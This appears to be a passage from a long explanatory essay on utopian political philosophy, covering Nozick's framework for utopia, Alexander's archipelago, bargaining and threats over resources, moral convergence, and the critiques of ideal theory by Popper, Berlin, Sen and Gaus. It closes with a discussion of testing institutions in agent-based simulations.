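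The fraction could also encourage recklessness. A ruler who believed that a happy, peaceful world had only 0.01% of the possible value might feel entitled to risk it for a 1% chance of a perfect one. Moorhouse and MacAskill's distinction between a better prospect and a permissible choice helps guard against this. MacAskill also writes that people should assume they have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like, so the ruler would be risking a world he knew was wonderful for one he could not describe. This uncertainty is part of MacAskill's reason for aiming at viatopia first.

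## Choosing a future when people want different ones

People could know exactly what every possible future would be like and still disagree about which to choose. Fernando and colleagues found supporters of green, primitivist, futurist and religious societies. A devout villager and an artist who lives as software might understand each other's worlds perfectly and still dread swapping, so any single design for everyone would be a dystopia for somebody.

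Voting may not produce a clear winner either. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three societies as follows:

- green, religious, futurist
- religious, futurist, green
- futurist, green, religious

Two-thirds of the voters prefer a green society to a religious one, two-thirds prefer a religious society to a futurist one, and two-thirds prefer a futurist society to a green one. Whichever society they get, two-thirds of them would prefer one specific alternative.

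Robert Nozick thought that no society could realise every social and political good at once. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), he tells the reader that his own favourite world "will not be precisely the one you would choose". People who want different worlds might live apart, trade, or think until they agree.

### Worlds that anyone may leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks you to imagine any world you like, including the other people in it. The world then comes into existence, but everyone in it has the same power as you. They can stay or leave for a world they imagine, and the people in that world can leave too. Nozick asks whether any world would keep its population, and what such worlds would have in common.

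He calls a world stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. The second condition excludes, for example, a world in which everybody waits on you. You might prefer that world, but you would expect your servants to leave.

Nozick calls a world that people are free to leave an "association", and a world that stops people from leaving for some association an "east-berlin". No absolute monarch could exploit the members of a stable association, because they would be better off in the same world without him. The same is true of any other group that everyone else would be better off without.

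Nozick then compares associations to employers. An association admits a newcomer only if its members gain at least as much from her presence as they give up for her. Associations compete for her, so she receives about as much as she contributes. She may gain even more, because she can enjoy living among talented people without their giving up anything. Nozick therefore expects people to prefer company as gifted as themselves, and concludes that no one will choose to be a queen bee.

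He admits he has not proved that stable worlds exist. In one of his examples, a community of n people produces n² units of wellbeing and shares them equally. Each person gets 100 units in a community of 100 and 200 units in a community of 200, so everybody keeps moving to a larger community. Large cities attract people for similar reasons, so free movement might lead to a few enormous communities instead of many small ones.

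Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) sets out Nozick's wider argument in three steps. A utopia is the best of all possible worlds. People differ too much for one world to be best for all. The only stable arrangement that can accommodate these differences is a *meta-utopia*, a framework in which people form and leave many communities, each with its own ideal. Nozick thinks this framework should be a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else.

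Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that people in Nozick's thought experiment can leave a world or create one at no cost. In real life, a community's stability is weaker evidence that its members like living there. The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains that they may also stay because moving is too expensive or because somebody forces them to. A community counts as a utopia for its members only if they would stay even if they could afford to move and nobody forced them to stay.

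### Islands and doors

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex Abridged, 2014), Scott Alexander describes a similar framework with a geography and a government. A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives start one with only wholesome films, libertarians start one without business regulations, and people who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge.

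Alexander starts from a weakness in the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. A tobacco advertisement injures nobody directly, but more people may get cancer where it hangs. If indirect harms like this count, opponents of gay marriage or home-schooling can claim indirect harms too, and the arguments never end. On the archipelago, each side can have its own island, so they don't have to settle these arguments.

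A united government, UniGov, stops the islands from invading or polluting one another. It also lets each island decide how much outside media to admit, so a community that doesn't want television can keep it out. Anyone who wants to leave gets a free ticket.

In Karnofsky's version, everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to the four worlds in his range. Each person chooses a door and a rule for reconsidering. Under one rule, she remembers that she can return to the waiting room at any time by silently reciting a pass code. Under another, she forgets that she can leave and finds herself back in the waiting room after ten years. People live long enough to spend 60 or 70 years behind each door twice, about 500 years in all. Anyone can design a new world and add it to the choices.

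The option to forget is useful because some people may enjoy a struggle only if they believe they cannot escape it. The automatic return after ten years keeps them from being stuck in the struggle for life, though that is a long time to spend in a world they hate. Karnofsky suggests that a world like this could work for everyone, but adds that perhaps it could not.

### Children, relatives and minds that cannot leave

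Children do not choose the island they are born on, so Alexander's UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and requires every child to take a class about the other islands and how to reach them. If anyone tries to stop a girl from reaching a UniGov embassy, UniGov burns their city. Alexander concedes that there is no perfect solution. UniGov promises each island control over what it hears from outside, but under these rules no community can keep its children from hearing about other ways of life. This exception is easy to defend for the children's sake, but their parents may see it as an attack on what they came to the island for.

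Adults can find it hard to leave too. Alexander notes that Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few do so for political reasons. They stay because of their property, jobs, friends and relatives. Advanced technology could replace the house and the income, but not the relatives. Family ties also weaken the right to leave a sector under Tegmark's benevolent dictator.

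Alexander also hopes that a right to leave will restrain oppressors, because factory owners need people to work in their factories. Nozick's bidding between associations similarly relies on people being useful. Both mechanisms would weaken under gradual disempowerment, because an island whose machines did the work could lose half its people without getting poorer. People would still want one another as friends and neighbours, but a shy person without unusual talents might get no offers. In Alexander's archipelago, that person could at least move to the capital, which must admit everyone.

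Some communities would endanger people outside them. UniGov can measure an island's carbon emissions fairly easily, but a deadly virus or dangerous AI developed on an island might do damage before anybody noticed. The more destructive the technology a small group can build, the more closely UniGov has to watch every island, which could mean inspecting the laboratories of people who moved there for privacy.

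A right to leave is no use to a being whose makers designed it to want to stay. Nozick noticed this problem in his own thought experiment. You could imagine slaves who want so much to be your slaves that no other world could lure them away. He therefore excludes any world whose description implies that its inhabitants most want to live in it. He also forbids you to give people a past that you know would cause them to want this, such as one of conditioning.

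Nozick can exclude such worlds, but anyone who builds a digital mind has to give it some wants. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could design minds that never complain about their servitude. Other communities might create minds that suffer and cannot tell anyone. To protect these beings, a framework would need rules about which minds people may create, and someone would have to inspect the computers.

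All of these remedies require an authority stronger than any community. Whoever captured UniGov could rewrite the class that all children take, or treat a rival's ideas as pollution. Alexander avoids this problem at the start because his wizard does not want to rule. The islands could control UniGov through the taxes they pay, but then a coalition of rich islands could turn it against poor ones. Alexander does not consider the archipelago a practical solution, partly because there is no empty frontier to settle. He recommends smaller steps in the same direction, such as leaving voluntary subcultures alone.

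### Trading when people value different things

Separate communities still have to divide the land, energy and stars among themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler coined the word "Paretotopia" for a future in which they could do so to almost everyone's advantage. The word refers to Pareto improvements, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Drexler argues that if AI hugely increases what people can produce, everyone could gain so much from an agreement that fighting over shares would make little sense.

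Suppose two rival countries have 50 units of resources each, and every doubling is worth the same to them. A country that attacks gets all 100 units if it wins and keeps 25 if it loses, so attacking is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 50%. Now suppose both could have 5,000 units by cooperating, while the winner of a war would get 10,000 and the loser would still have 25. Winning would be one doubling better than sharing, but losing would be more than seven doublings worse. Attacking would then be worthwhile only if the chance of winning were above 88%.

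The result depends on the assumption about doublings. A country that valued its ten-thousandth unit as much as its first would attack if its odds of winning were roughly even. Abundance therefore does more to pacify people who want a comfortable life than those who want as much of the universe as they can get.

People can also trade for moral reasons. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob starts to recycle in return for Annie's promise to stop littering, and both believe the world has improved. Similarly, a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well, provided this was cheap.

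Groups that want different futures could gain enormously by trading galaxies. In one thought experiment, two groups, the gardeners and the settlers, each start with half of the Milky Way and half of the other 20 billion or so galaxies that humanity could affect. The gardeners want to make Earth and the rest of the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and don't care about other galaxies. The settlers want as many happy lives as possible and don't mind where. Without a trade, each group can achieve about half of what it wants. If the gardeners swap their distant galaxies for the settlers' half of the Milky Way, the gardeners get everything they want and the settlers get all but about one 20-billionth of what they want.

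The swap could work even if the settlers started with only 1% of everything. They would go from getting 1% of what they want to getting nearly 100%, and the gardeners would go from 99% to 100%. The gardeners could demand a lot in return, but they have no use for the galaxies, so they should accept almost any offer.

Trade achieves much less when both groups want the same galaxies for different purposes. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, so they have less to offer each other than either could offer Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. Sometimes people can find a *hybrid good* that serves two aims. For example, if one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they might create beings who are very blissful and very wise. But if each group has an exact idea of the most valuable use of a galaxy, any compromise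 may be almost worthless to both.

More people may want galaxies once everybody is rich. Someone who would now accept a comfortable life as her share might already have every comfort by the time of the negotiations, and ask for stars instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if people with altruistic aims made up one in 1,000 of the population, they might make up about one in 100 of those then competing for ever more resources. People with altruistic aims could get more from an early bargain, but the people making it would know less about what they were giving away.

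The outcome also depends on the rules of the negotiation. Under simple majority rule, the gardeners could ban the settlement of other galaxies without giving anything up, and the settlers would lose nearly everything. If only a few people held power, the negotiation might not include any settlers.

### How threats can undo the gain

A person can get something from others by offering them what they want or by threatening what they care about. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over his resources. Either Bob loses his resources or the animals suffer, and both outcomes are worse for him than if Alice did not exist.

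Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would let strangers trade without trusting each other. But the same technology could also help someone making a threat, because a threat is more frightening when the person making it has irrevocably committed to carrying it out.

Suppose that the gardeners and settlers have made their swap, and that an extortionist then takes control of a tenth of the settlers' galaxies. The settlers refuse his demands, so he fills those galaxies with suffering minds. How bad this is depends on how much suffering counts compared with happiness. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that it should count about 4 to 10 times as much. The figures below are arithmetic:

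| Outcome | Value to the gardeners | Value to the settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps half of everything | 50% | 50% |
| They swap | 100% | Almost 100% |
| They swap, the extortionist carries out his threat, and suffering counts 4 times as much | 100% | 50% |
| The same, but suffering counts 10 times as much | 100% | −10% |

With a weight of four, the threat cancels everything the settlers gained from trade, and with ten, they would have preferred an empty universe.

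Never giving in can deter threats, because nobody gains from threatening a person who always refuses, but only if the extortionist believes in the refusal before he commits himself. If he wrongly expects the victim to give in, the suffering happens anyway. A law against threats would be better, though Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would accept one or that it would last. They say they have not studied threats in depth, and that little has been published on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

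If mostly-great futures are rare, they still consider trade the most likely route to one. They think that if people could prevent threats, trade would fall short mainly on linear views, whose holders would compete for galaxies and have little room to compromise.

### Agreement after reflection

People would not need to bargain if they came to want the same thing. This is part of the hope behind a long reflection, a proposed stable and safe period in which humanity works out what it should aim for. Forethought's essay gives a demanding condition for success, which it calls WAM-convergence. Most people with power must agree (*widespread*), the view they agree on must be correct (*accurate*), and they must act on it (*motivational*).

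Moorhouse and MacAskill need people who are motivated to do whatever is best, since only they would change course if reflection led them to an unexpected conclusion. A woman with this motivation may help the poor because she currently believes that doing so is best. Another may help them because she cares about them, and continue even if she learned that something else would do more good.

Some evidence suggests that people's values are already converging. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, many countries have abolished slavery, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this proves little, because people who agree about health and wealth may disagree about what matters once everybody has both, just as theories of wellbeing do. Two people who start together and walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but they may end up far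 apart if they walk a hundred miles.

People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church supported polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If the world becomes more uniform for reasons like this, that isn't evidence that people are discovering the truth.

Whether the past looks like progress also depends on one's values. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may regard smaller families as a huge loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Many groups also won their rights by protesting and going on strike. Chickens and other animals cannot do this, so similar gains may not extend to them.

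### Why the essay doubts convergence on either theory of morality

Moral realism, as Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term, holds that there are facts about what is good that do not depend on what anybody thinks. If such facts exist, careful people could converge on them. But most of those people might find the truth strange or even repellent, and they would still have to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong automatically motivates a person to avoid it. If it does, people may avoid learning the truth, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Otherwise, they may accept the truth and ignore it, like people who agree that they should give but keep the money.

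Moral anti-realism denies that there are such facts. The essay concentrates on *subjectivism*, which says that the right view for a person is the one she would hold after reflecting in the way she thinks best. This makes it easier for her to care about the answer, but gives much less reason to expect other people to reach the same one. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which possible experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such agreement to picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People would also choose different ways to reflect, since some trust their intuitions and others prefer simple theories.

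On the opposing view, many moral disputes come from factual mistakes or bad logic, and superintelligent advisers could correct both. Wealth might also help, because a person who already has everything she wants for herself can spend the rest on others at little sacrifice. And people who care about the distant future tend to save more, so they could gradually own more of the world.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and people might pick AI advisers the same way. They also doubt that wealth makes people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%, but they give away only around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. This is a fair warning, but billionaires can still buy status and power with more money, so it does not establish what people would do if they had nothing left to want. Patient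 savers may also have selfish or mistaken reasons for being patient.

Two parts of the case for convergence survive these replies. The comparison with the walkers assumes that people's views change partly at random, but good arguments could move people toward the same views, as they have in mathematics. The best experiences might have a similar effect if anyone who had them could tell how good they were. The objection to convergence under anti-realism depends on fussy views, on which few futures are nearly as good as the best. If many futures are nearly that good, people don't have to agree on a single one, and rough agreement about happiness, freedom and knowledge may be enough.

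Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence were possible, without claiming that it is likely. Someone who expects no convergence might conclude that she should seize as much power as possible for her own values. But Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a person with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold over her lifetime, and so raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what she could achieve with total power. If humans, and even AIs and aliens, would broadly converge, she could probably do more good by slightly reducing the risk of catastrophe or slightly improving the future.

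### Whether a framework can be neutral

Nozick's framework gives great weight to choice and the right to leave, so it is less neutral between views of the good life than it seems. Many people's ideals give those values little weight. A monk may believe that a binding vow is worth more because he cannot take it back. A traditional community may think that children who know they can leave will never fully belong.

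Nozick distinguishes three attitudes people can have towards their own utopia. Existentialists are content to live in it themselves, missionaries want to persuade others to join, and imperialists are willing to force them to. His framework stops the imperialists. When they complain, he answers that "you can't satisfy everybody", especially people who are satisfied only when somebody else is not.

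Bader defends this answer. The framework lets imperialists run a community on their own principles and forbids them only to impose those principles on others. He also argues that people's wishes about their own community should come first because everyone can have those wishes fulfilled at once, whereas an imperialist's wish about his neighbours can be fulfilled only if theirs are not.

Mark Fowler criticises the framework argument in *Stability and Utopia*, and Bader quotes his objection that the communities see the minimal state as "forcing its ideals on them". Bader accepts that every framework, including Nozick's, imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one. He also doubts that Nozick's framework can inspire anyone who does not already value free choice or diversity. He thinks it is special because it is compatible with everybody's wishes about their own community.

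This is a good reason to prefer the framework to a single compulsory utopia, but it does not make the framework neutral. A woman who believes that the next island tortures animals may have no wish to rule her neighbours or change their religion. Yet her demand that they stop the torture concerns other people's community, so Bader's argument gives it no more weight than an imperialist's demand. A defender could reply that the framework would protect human slaves on that island because they have a right to leave, but this helps the animals only if they have rights too.

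According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick wrote in 2001 that a society should enforce only an "ethics of respect", made up of rights against interference. That leaves open whose rights count. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he gives the right to leave to "rational" creatures, meaning all beings with whatever properties give humans their full rights, but he declines to say what those properties are. The founders of a real framework would have to decide whether a digital mind has them, and communities that disagreed could not settle the question by separating.

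## Whether knowing the ideal helps to choose the next step

Even if the founders of a framework like Nozick's all came to want the same society, they would still have to decide which law to change first. Several philosophers and economists argue that the seemingly natural method, working backwards from the society they want, is dangerous or doesn't work.

### Popper on force and testing

Karl Popper wrote mostly about science, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that the general public knows him best for his critique of totalitarianism. Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, attacks the view that politics is rational only if it serves an ultimate end, so that people need a blueprint of the ideal state before they can act sensibly. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

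1. Science cannot tell people which ends to choose, and argument cannot always settle a dispute between two ideals.
2. Utopians can carry out a plan only if its aim is fixed, so they have to win over or crush people with rival ideals.
3. The way to an ideal society is long, and people's ideas change in the meantime. If the aim changes too, the steps already taken may lead away from it, so utopians also have to suppress new ideas.
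4. Therefore steering by an ideal society is likely to lead to violence.

The second premise is true of utopians who insist on reaching their ideal society. But a party can campaign for an ideal society, lose an election, and let its opponents undo half of its work. That party has not crushed anyone, though its plan may then make no progress, as Popper warns.

Popper would rather have people attack the most urgent evils around them one by one, for example with a minimum income or new hospitals, without a picture of the end-state. This approach is called *piecemeal engineering*, or protopianism. MacAskill objects to it and prefers to aim at viatopia. Popper thinks people agree about evils much more easily than about ideals, because those who suffer from poverty or war can describe what it is like. This is plausible for hunger, but less so for abortion or factory farming, which some people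 consider moral catastrophes and others consider acceptable. Farmed animals also can't describe their suffering to us.

Karl Popper insists that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". He would therefore not accept the happiness of 10^16 future people as an excuse for present misery. His rule still seems to allow ordinary sacrifices, such as a tax to pay for sewers that will last a century.

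Popper's other argument, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), is about testing:

1. People learn whether a reform works by comparing its results with what they expected.
2. If a government rebuilds a whole society at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.
3. The upheaval makes many people complain, and planners who learn to ignore complaints will miss the justified ones.
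4. Therefore the planners cannot learn from their mistakes until the damage is large and hard to undo.

Suppose a government is considering ten reforms. It could adopt any combination, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible societies. If it adopts all ten together, it observes only one new society and has to guess what each reform contributed. If it adopts one a year, it can compare each year with the last and repeal a reform that goes wrong. But it sees each reform only alongside the earlier ones, so it could reject a reform that would have worked in a different combination.

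### Berlin on goods that conflict

Popper was worried about people who disagree with one another. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, thought that even one perfectly wise person could not design a perfect society. His argument, which he restated in "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), is short:

1. Liberty, equality, justice and mercy are each worth having for their own sake.
2. Some of these goods conflict by their nature. A judge who shows mercy gives an offender less than strict justice demands, and complete liberty for the strong endangers the weak.
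3. Therefore no society can fully realise all of them.

Abundance would remove some conflicts. A rich enough country can fund both hospitals and theatres, but its judges still cannot make a criminal sentence both merciful and strictly just.

Berlin's conclusion rules out a perfect society, but not a best one. Nobody can cook a dish that is both as sweet and as sour as possible, yet some sweet-and-sour recipes are better than others. To rule out a best society, Berlin needs his further claim that there is no common scale for weighing goods such as liberty and equality. If he is right, several mixtures of the two might be neither better nor worse than one another, and the measure of value that Moorhouse and MacAskill use would not work. Berlin recommended compromise and, like Popper, put preventing extreme suffering first.

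### Sen's paintings and mountains

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen sees two problems with starting from a perfectly just society. People may never agree on one, even if they are impartial and open-minded. And choosing between available policies requires a way to compare them, which makes the search for perfection redundant.

In a talk on *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) illustrated the first problem with three children who want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. Each has a good claim, and careful people might never agree on whose is strongest.

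His case for redundancy can be set out like this:

1. To choose between two imperfect options, people need to know which is better.
2. They can often know this without knowing what the best option would be.
3. Knowing the best option does not tell them which of the other two is better.
4. Therefore a picture of the perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for the choice.

Sen (2008), in a lecture also called *The Idea of Justice*, supports the second premise by pointing out that someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture. Knowing the best may not help even when it is undisputed. Nobody needs to know that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world to compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. Sen's political example compares the United States with and without medical insurance for the more than 40 million people who then lacked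 it. The version with insurance is plainly better, though neither is perfectly just.

The third premise may be more surprising, because it seems that people could rank societies by their distance from the ideal. Sen explains that societies can depart from an ideal in different respects, and people cannot tell from the ideal how much each departure matters. In openDemocracy's example, someone can consider the *Mona Lisa* the most perfect picture without having said whether she prefers Picasso or Van Gogh.

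For example, suppose the ideal society scores 10 for liberty and 10 for equality. Country A scores 9 and 5, and country B scores 6 and 9. If both values count equally, A falls short by 6 points in total and B by 5, so B is closer to the ideal. If liberty counts double, A falls short by 7 and B by 9, so A is closer to the same ideal.

A society that resembles the ideal may not even be a good substitute for it. In another of Sen's examples, a drinker likes red wine best and white wine second. A mixture of the two resembles red wine more than white wine does, but she may well like it least of the three.

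Comparisons do not always lead to an ideal either. Sen doubts that people can choose between a top tax rate of 40% and one of 41% on grounds of justice alone, but they can still agree that slavery is unjust. Comparisons can also form a cycle in which every option loses to another, as in the vote between green, religious and futurist societies.

One criticism of the mountain analogy, made by a reviewer in La Vie des idées, is that climbers already know they are comparing heights, whereas in questions of justice, choosing the standard is part of the task. Before comparing two countries, for instance, someone has to decide whether to measure liberty or collective happiness.

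Sen's main target is the philosopher John Rawls, who described the principles of a just society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under these principles, everyone has the same basic liberties and a fair chance at every position, and any inequalities must benefit the worst-off most. Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, replies that the principles do not prescribe one perfect set of institutions. For example, affirmative action may be necessary for fair opportunity in a racist society but may violate it in a society without prejudice. Valentini adds that people need an account of full justice to know when a society has achieved it.

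These replies support having a standard, which Sen can accept, more than they support having a picture of the ideal society. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because one way to discover our standards is to imagine a society that meets them and see what is missing.

### When a good step blocks a better one

In "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons gives a different reason for wanting to know the ideal. A reform can make a society more just today but block a larger improvement later. Someone who only compares the immediate results of two reforms may choose one that leaves no way to reach the ideal.

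Suppose 40 million people in a country have no medical insurance. The government can require employers to insure their workers, which covers 30 million people at once. But employers, insurers and insured workers then resist any further change, so the other 10 million stay uninsured. Alternatively, the government can spend five years building a public scheme that will cover everyone, but nobody gains anything until it is finished.

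With the public scheme, people go without insurance for a total of 5 × 40 million = 200 million person-years. The employers' scheme adds 10 million person-years every year, so its total is lower for the first 20 years and higher after that.

A reformer who compared only next year's two societies would choose the employers' scheme without noticing this. Simmons is right that the reformer has to look further ahead, but she only has to compare two paths, and the calculation doesn't involve a perfectly just society. Sen could recommend the same comparison.

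Choosing the next step without a view of justice is harder when one group bears the losses and another gets the benefits. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) describes a more just society that people can reach only by sacrificing one generation for later ones. The post argues that theories about such choices need a theory of perfect justice. That seems more than the case requires. People have to know what the generations owe one another, but they could know that without knowing what a perfect tax system or school would look like.

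### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Even if reformers know the ideal, moving closer to it can be a mistake. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition of an optimum cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

As an illustration, imagine a chemical that costs £20 a unit to make and does £40 of damage to the neighbours. If factories sell Q units, the price is £(120 − Q). In an ideal market, firms compete and pay a pollution tax of £40 a unit. At present one company has a monopoly and there is no tax. The value of each arrangement is what the chemical is worth to buyers, minus the cost of making it and the damage it does, which comes to 60Q − Q²/2:

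| Arrangement | Units sold | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 50 | £1,750 |
| Competition, no tax | 100 | £1,000 |
| Monopoly, tax | 30 | £1,350 |
| Competition, tax | 60 | £1,800 |

The monopolist sells few units to keep the price high, which happens to limit the pollution. If parliament rejects the tax and a reformer introduces competition anyway, the value falls from £1,750 to £1,000. If the monopoly is too powerful to break up, introducing the tax alone also makes things worse. Things get better only if both reforms are made together.

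Two reforms can each do harm alone but work as a pair. This is a problem for anyone who treats an ideal as a checklist, and also for Popper's piecemeal approach. A careful government that tried one reform at a time would see that each did harm, repeal it, and never discover the benefit of combining them.

Lipsey and Lancaster's result matters when the effect of one reform depends on another, and reformers have to study their society to find out whether it does. The result does not show that every partial reform backfires. Feeding hungry people, for example, does good in nearly any society.

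### Gaus's landscape

The chemical market's present arrangement is better than either arrangement one reform away, but it is not the best. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. He imagines a landscape in which similar societies lie close together and more just ones lie higher.

If the landscape has a single smooth peak, people who always step upwards will reach the top without knowing where it is, and Sen is right that the ideal is redundant. If height varies at random from one society to the next, people can't learn anything about one society by studying another, so they can't plan a route. Gaus is interested in the *rugged* landscapes in between, which have several peaks separated by valleys because institutions affect one another's results.

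Here is a simple rugged landscape with nine societies in a row. The scores are invented, and moving to a neighbouring society takes ten years:

| Society | Justice | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | ■■■■■ |
| 2 | 60 | ■■■■■■ |
| 3 | 50 | ■■■■■ |
| 4 (the present) | 40 | ■■■■ |
| 5 | 30 | ■■■ |
| 6 | 20 | ■■ |
| 7 | 50 | ■■■■■ |
| 8 | 90 | ■■■■■■■■■ |
| 9 | 70 | ■■■■■■■ |

From society 4, the only way to make society more just leads to society 3 and then to society 2. Improvement stops there because both neighbouring societies are less just, and the people are now six steps from society 8, the most just society, instead of four. To reach society 8 from the present, they would first have to make their society less just for twenty years.

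The detour might be worth it if they could trust the scores, but Gaus argues that people judge nearby societies much better than distant ones. They know roughly how their neighbours, courts and employers would behave under slightly different rules, because most of their experience would still apply. Each change makes that experience less useful. For example, a reader can predict a good deal about a world without cancer, but very little about one in which people redesign their own minds.

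This leads to what Gaus calls "the Choice", between a fairly certain improvement nearby and an uncertain ideal far away. Suppose people add up their society's score in each of the next ten decades. Climbing to society 2 and staying there gives 50 + 9 × 60 = 590. Crossing the valley gives 30 + 20 + 50 + 7 × 90 = 730 if society 8 is as good as it looks. If its real score is only 30 and people are stuck there, the total is 310. Crossing the valley is the better bet only if the chance that society 8 is as good as it looks is above two-thirds.

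If each step away from the present leaves a 95% chance that the picture is still accurate, the chance for society 8 is 0.95^4, or about 81%, and they should set out. At 90% a step, the chance is about 66%, which is just too low. So the decision can depend on a small difference in how accurately people imagine other societies. The case for setting out is somewhat stronger over fifty decades instead of ten, because a chance of about 52% would then be enough.

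Popper would reject the sum itself, because those who live in societies 5 and 6 suffer for the benefit of people born later.

However, people can sometimes look beyond their own neighbourhood. A monarchy thinking of becoming a republic, for example, can study existing ones. New technology can also change the scores, which might later open a way up for a society stuck on the lower peak. Gaus also thinks that people with different ideals explore more of the landscape than people who share one, although they will not agree on which peak is highest. He therefore prefers an open society, with rules that people of many outlooks can live under, to one organised around a single ideal.

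### Utopias that are not blueprints

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls defended a "realistic utopia", which takes people as they are and imagines the best laws they could live under. Valentini points out that Rawls wanted his principles to suit a world with moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Showing that a decent society is possible, even without a route to it, gives people a reason not to become cynical, and cynical people may never attempt even the nearby reforms. But Rawls holds scarcity and human nature fixed, which is a weakness if technology could end scarcity and alter human nature.

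The sociologist Erik Olin Wright looked for pieces of a better society that already exist. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he discusses Wikipedia, the worker-owned Mondragon cooperatives in Spain, and the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where residents helped decide the public budget. He asks whether an alternative is desirable, whether it would keep working once adopted, and whether people could achieve it from present conditions.

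Wright's examples partly answer both Popper and Gaus, because people can visit a cooperative and see what goes wrong. They are less informative about a whole economy of cooperatives. Mondragon buys from ordinary companies, competes with them, and can copy their prices and inventions, which it could not do if there were no ordinary companies left.

The sociologist Ruth Levitas treats utopia as a way to criticise the present rather than as a goal. In *Utopia as Method* (2013), she recommends identifying the picture of a good society implicit in a political programme, asking what kind of people would flourish in it, and then describing its institutions, always provisionally, in enough detail for others to argue with.

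Her method works rather well on Popper. He tells his readers to give up dreaming about distant ideals, but he also wants a minimum income for all, equal opportunities, an international police force, and a right for everyone to arrange their own life. Together, these describe a society that did not exist anywhere in 1947. Popper would answer that each item removes a specific evil and that he would give up any that failed. That answer is fair, but it means he objects to how utopians hold their ideals, not to picturing a better world.

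A utopia has to meet a much lower standard to be useful for criticism than for planning. A reader can use Wright's cooperatives to question why most workers have no vote at work, even if an economy of cooperatives turned out to be society 6 in the landscape.

### Testing institutions in a simulation

Popper thought that nobody could test a plan for a whole society without imposing it on real people. *Artificial Utopia* (Oswald, 2025) proposes trying such plans on a computer first. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no results of its own.

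Oswald concentrates on citizen assemblies and democratic firms. In a citizen assembly, members of the public deliberate about a political issue, usually only to advise a government. In a democratic firm, workers take part in running the business. A model could simulate an assembly from the selection of its members to its decision, including what might happen if the assembly had real power. Democratic firms could compete with conventional ones in a simulated market.

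Most of this would use *agent-based models*, in which many simulated people each follow their own rules and the modeller observes the combined result. The agents could learn by trial and error, or they could use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to argue in ordinary language. Researchers have already simulated a society of small communities that plan production according to need and trade with one another outside conventional markets, but Oswald notes that such studies have produced few lessons for policy.

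A simulation would avoid part of Popper's argument. The government with ten possible reforms could run all 1,024 combinations a hundred times each, without harming anyone, and see which reforms depend on one another. It could find pairs, such as competition and the pollution tax, that work only together.

But the results depend on how the simulated people behave. Oswald considers empirical validity perhaps the greatest difficulty. A modeller can check the agents against existing societies, but a utopia is interesting because it differs from those, so simulations also face Gaus's problem with distant societies. Language models add a further problem, because they learn from texts written in present-day cultures, and nobody knows whether they can represent people whose values change because they live under new institutions.

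Oswald cites an experiment in which deliberation made participants more polarised, although supporters of assemblies often expect it to bring people closer together. A modeller could write rules for the agents that produce either result. Making the agents more detailed does not necessarily help, because each added feature may also be wrong.

Failure in a simulation may therefore be more informative than success. If democratic firms go bankrupt even when the modeller assumes that their members are honest and well informed, their supporters have a problem to solve. Oswald lists some problems that real firms have had, such as keeping unprofitable departments open and hiring friends and relatives. If the simulated firms prosper, the next step is still to try one in a real town.

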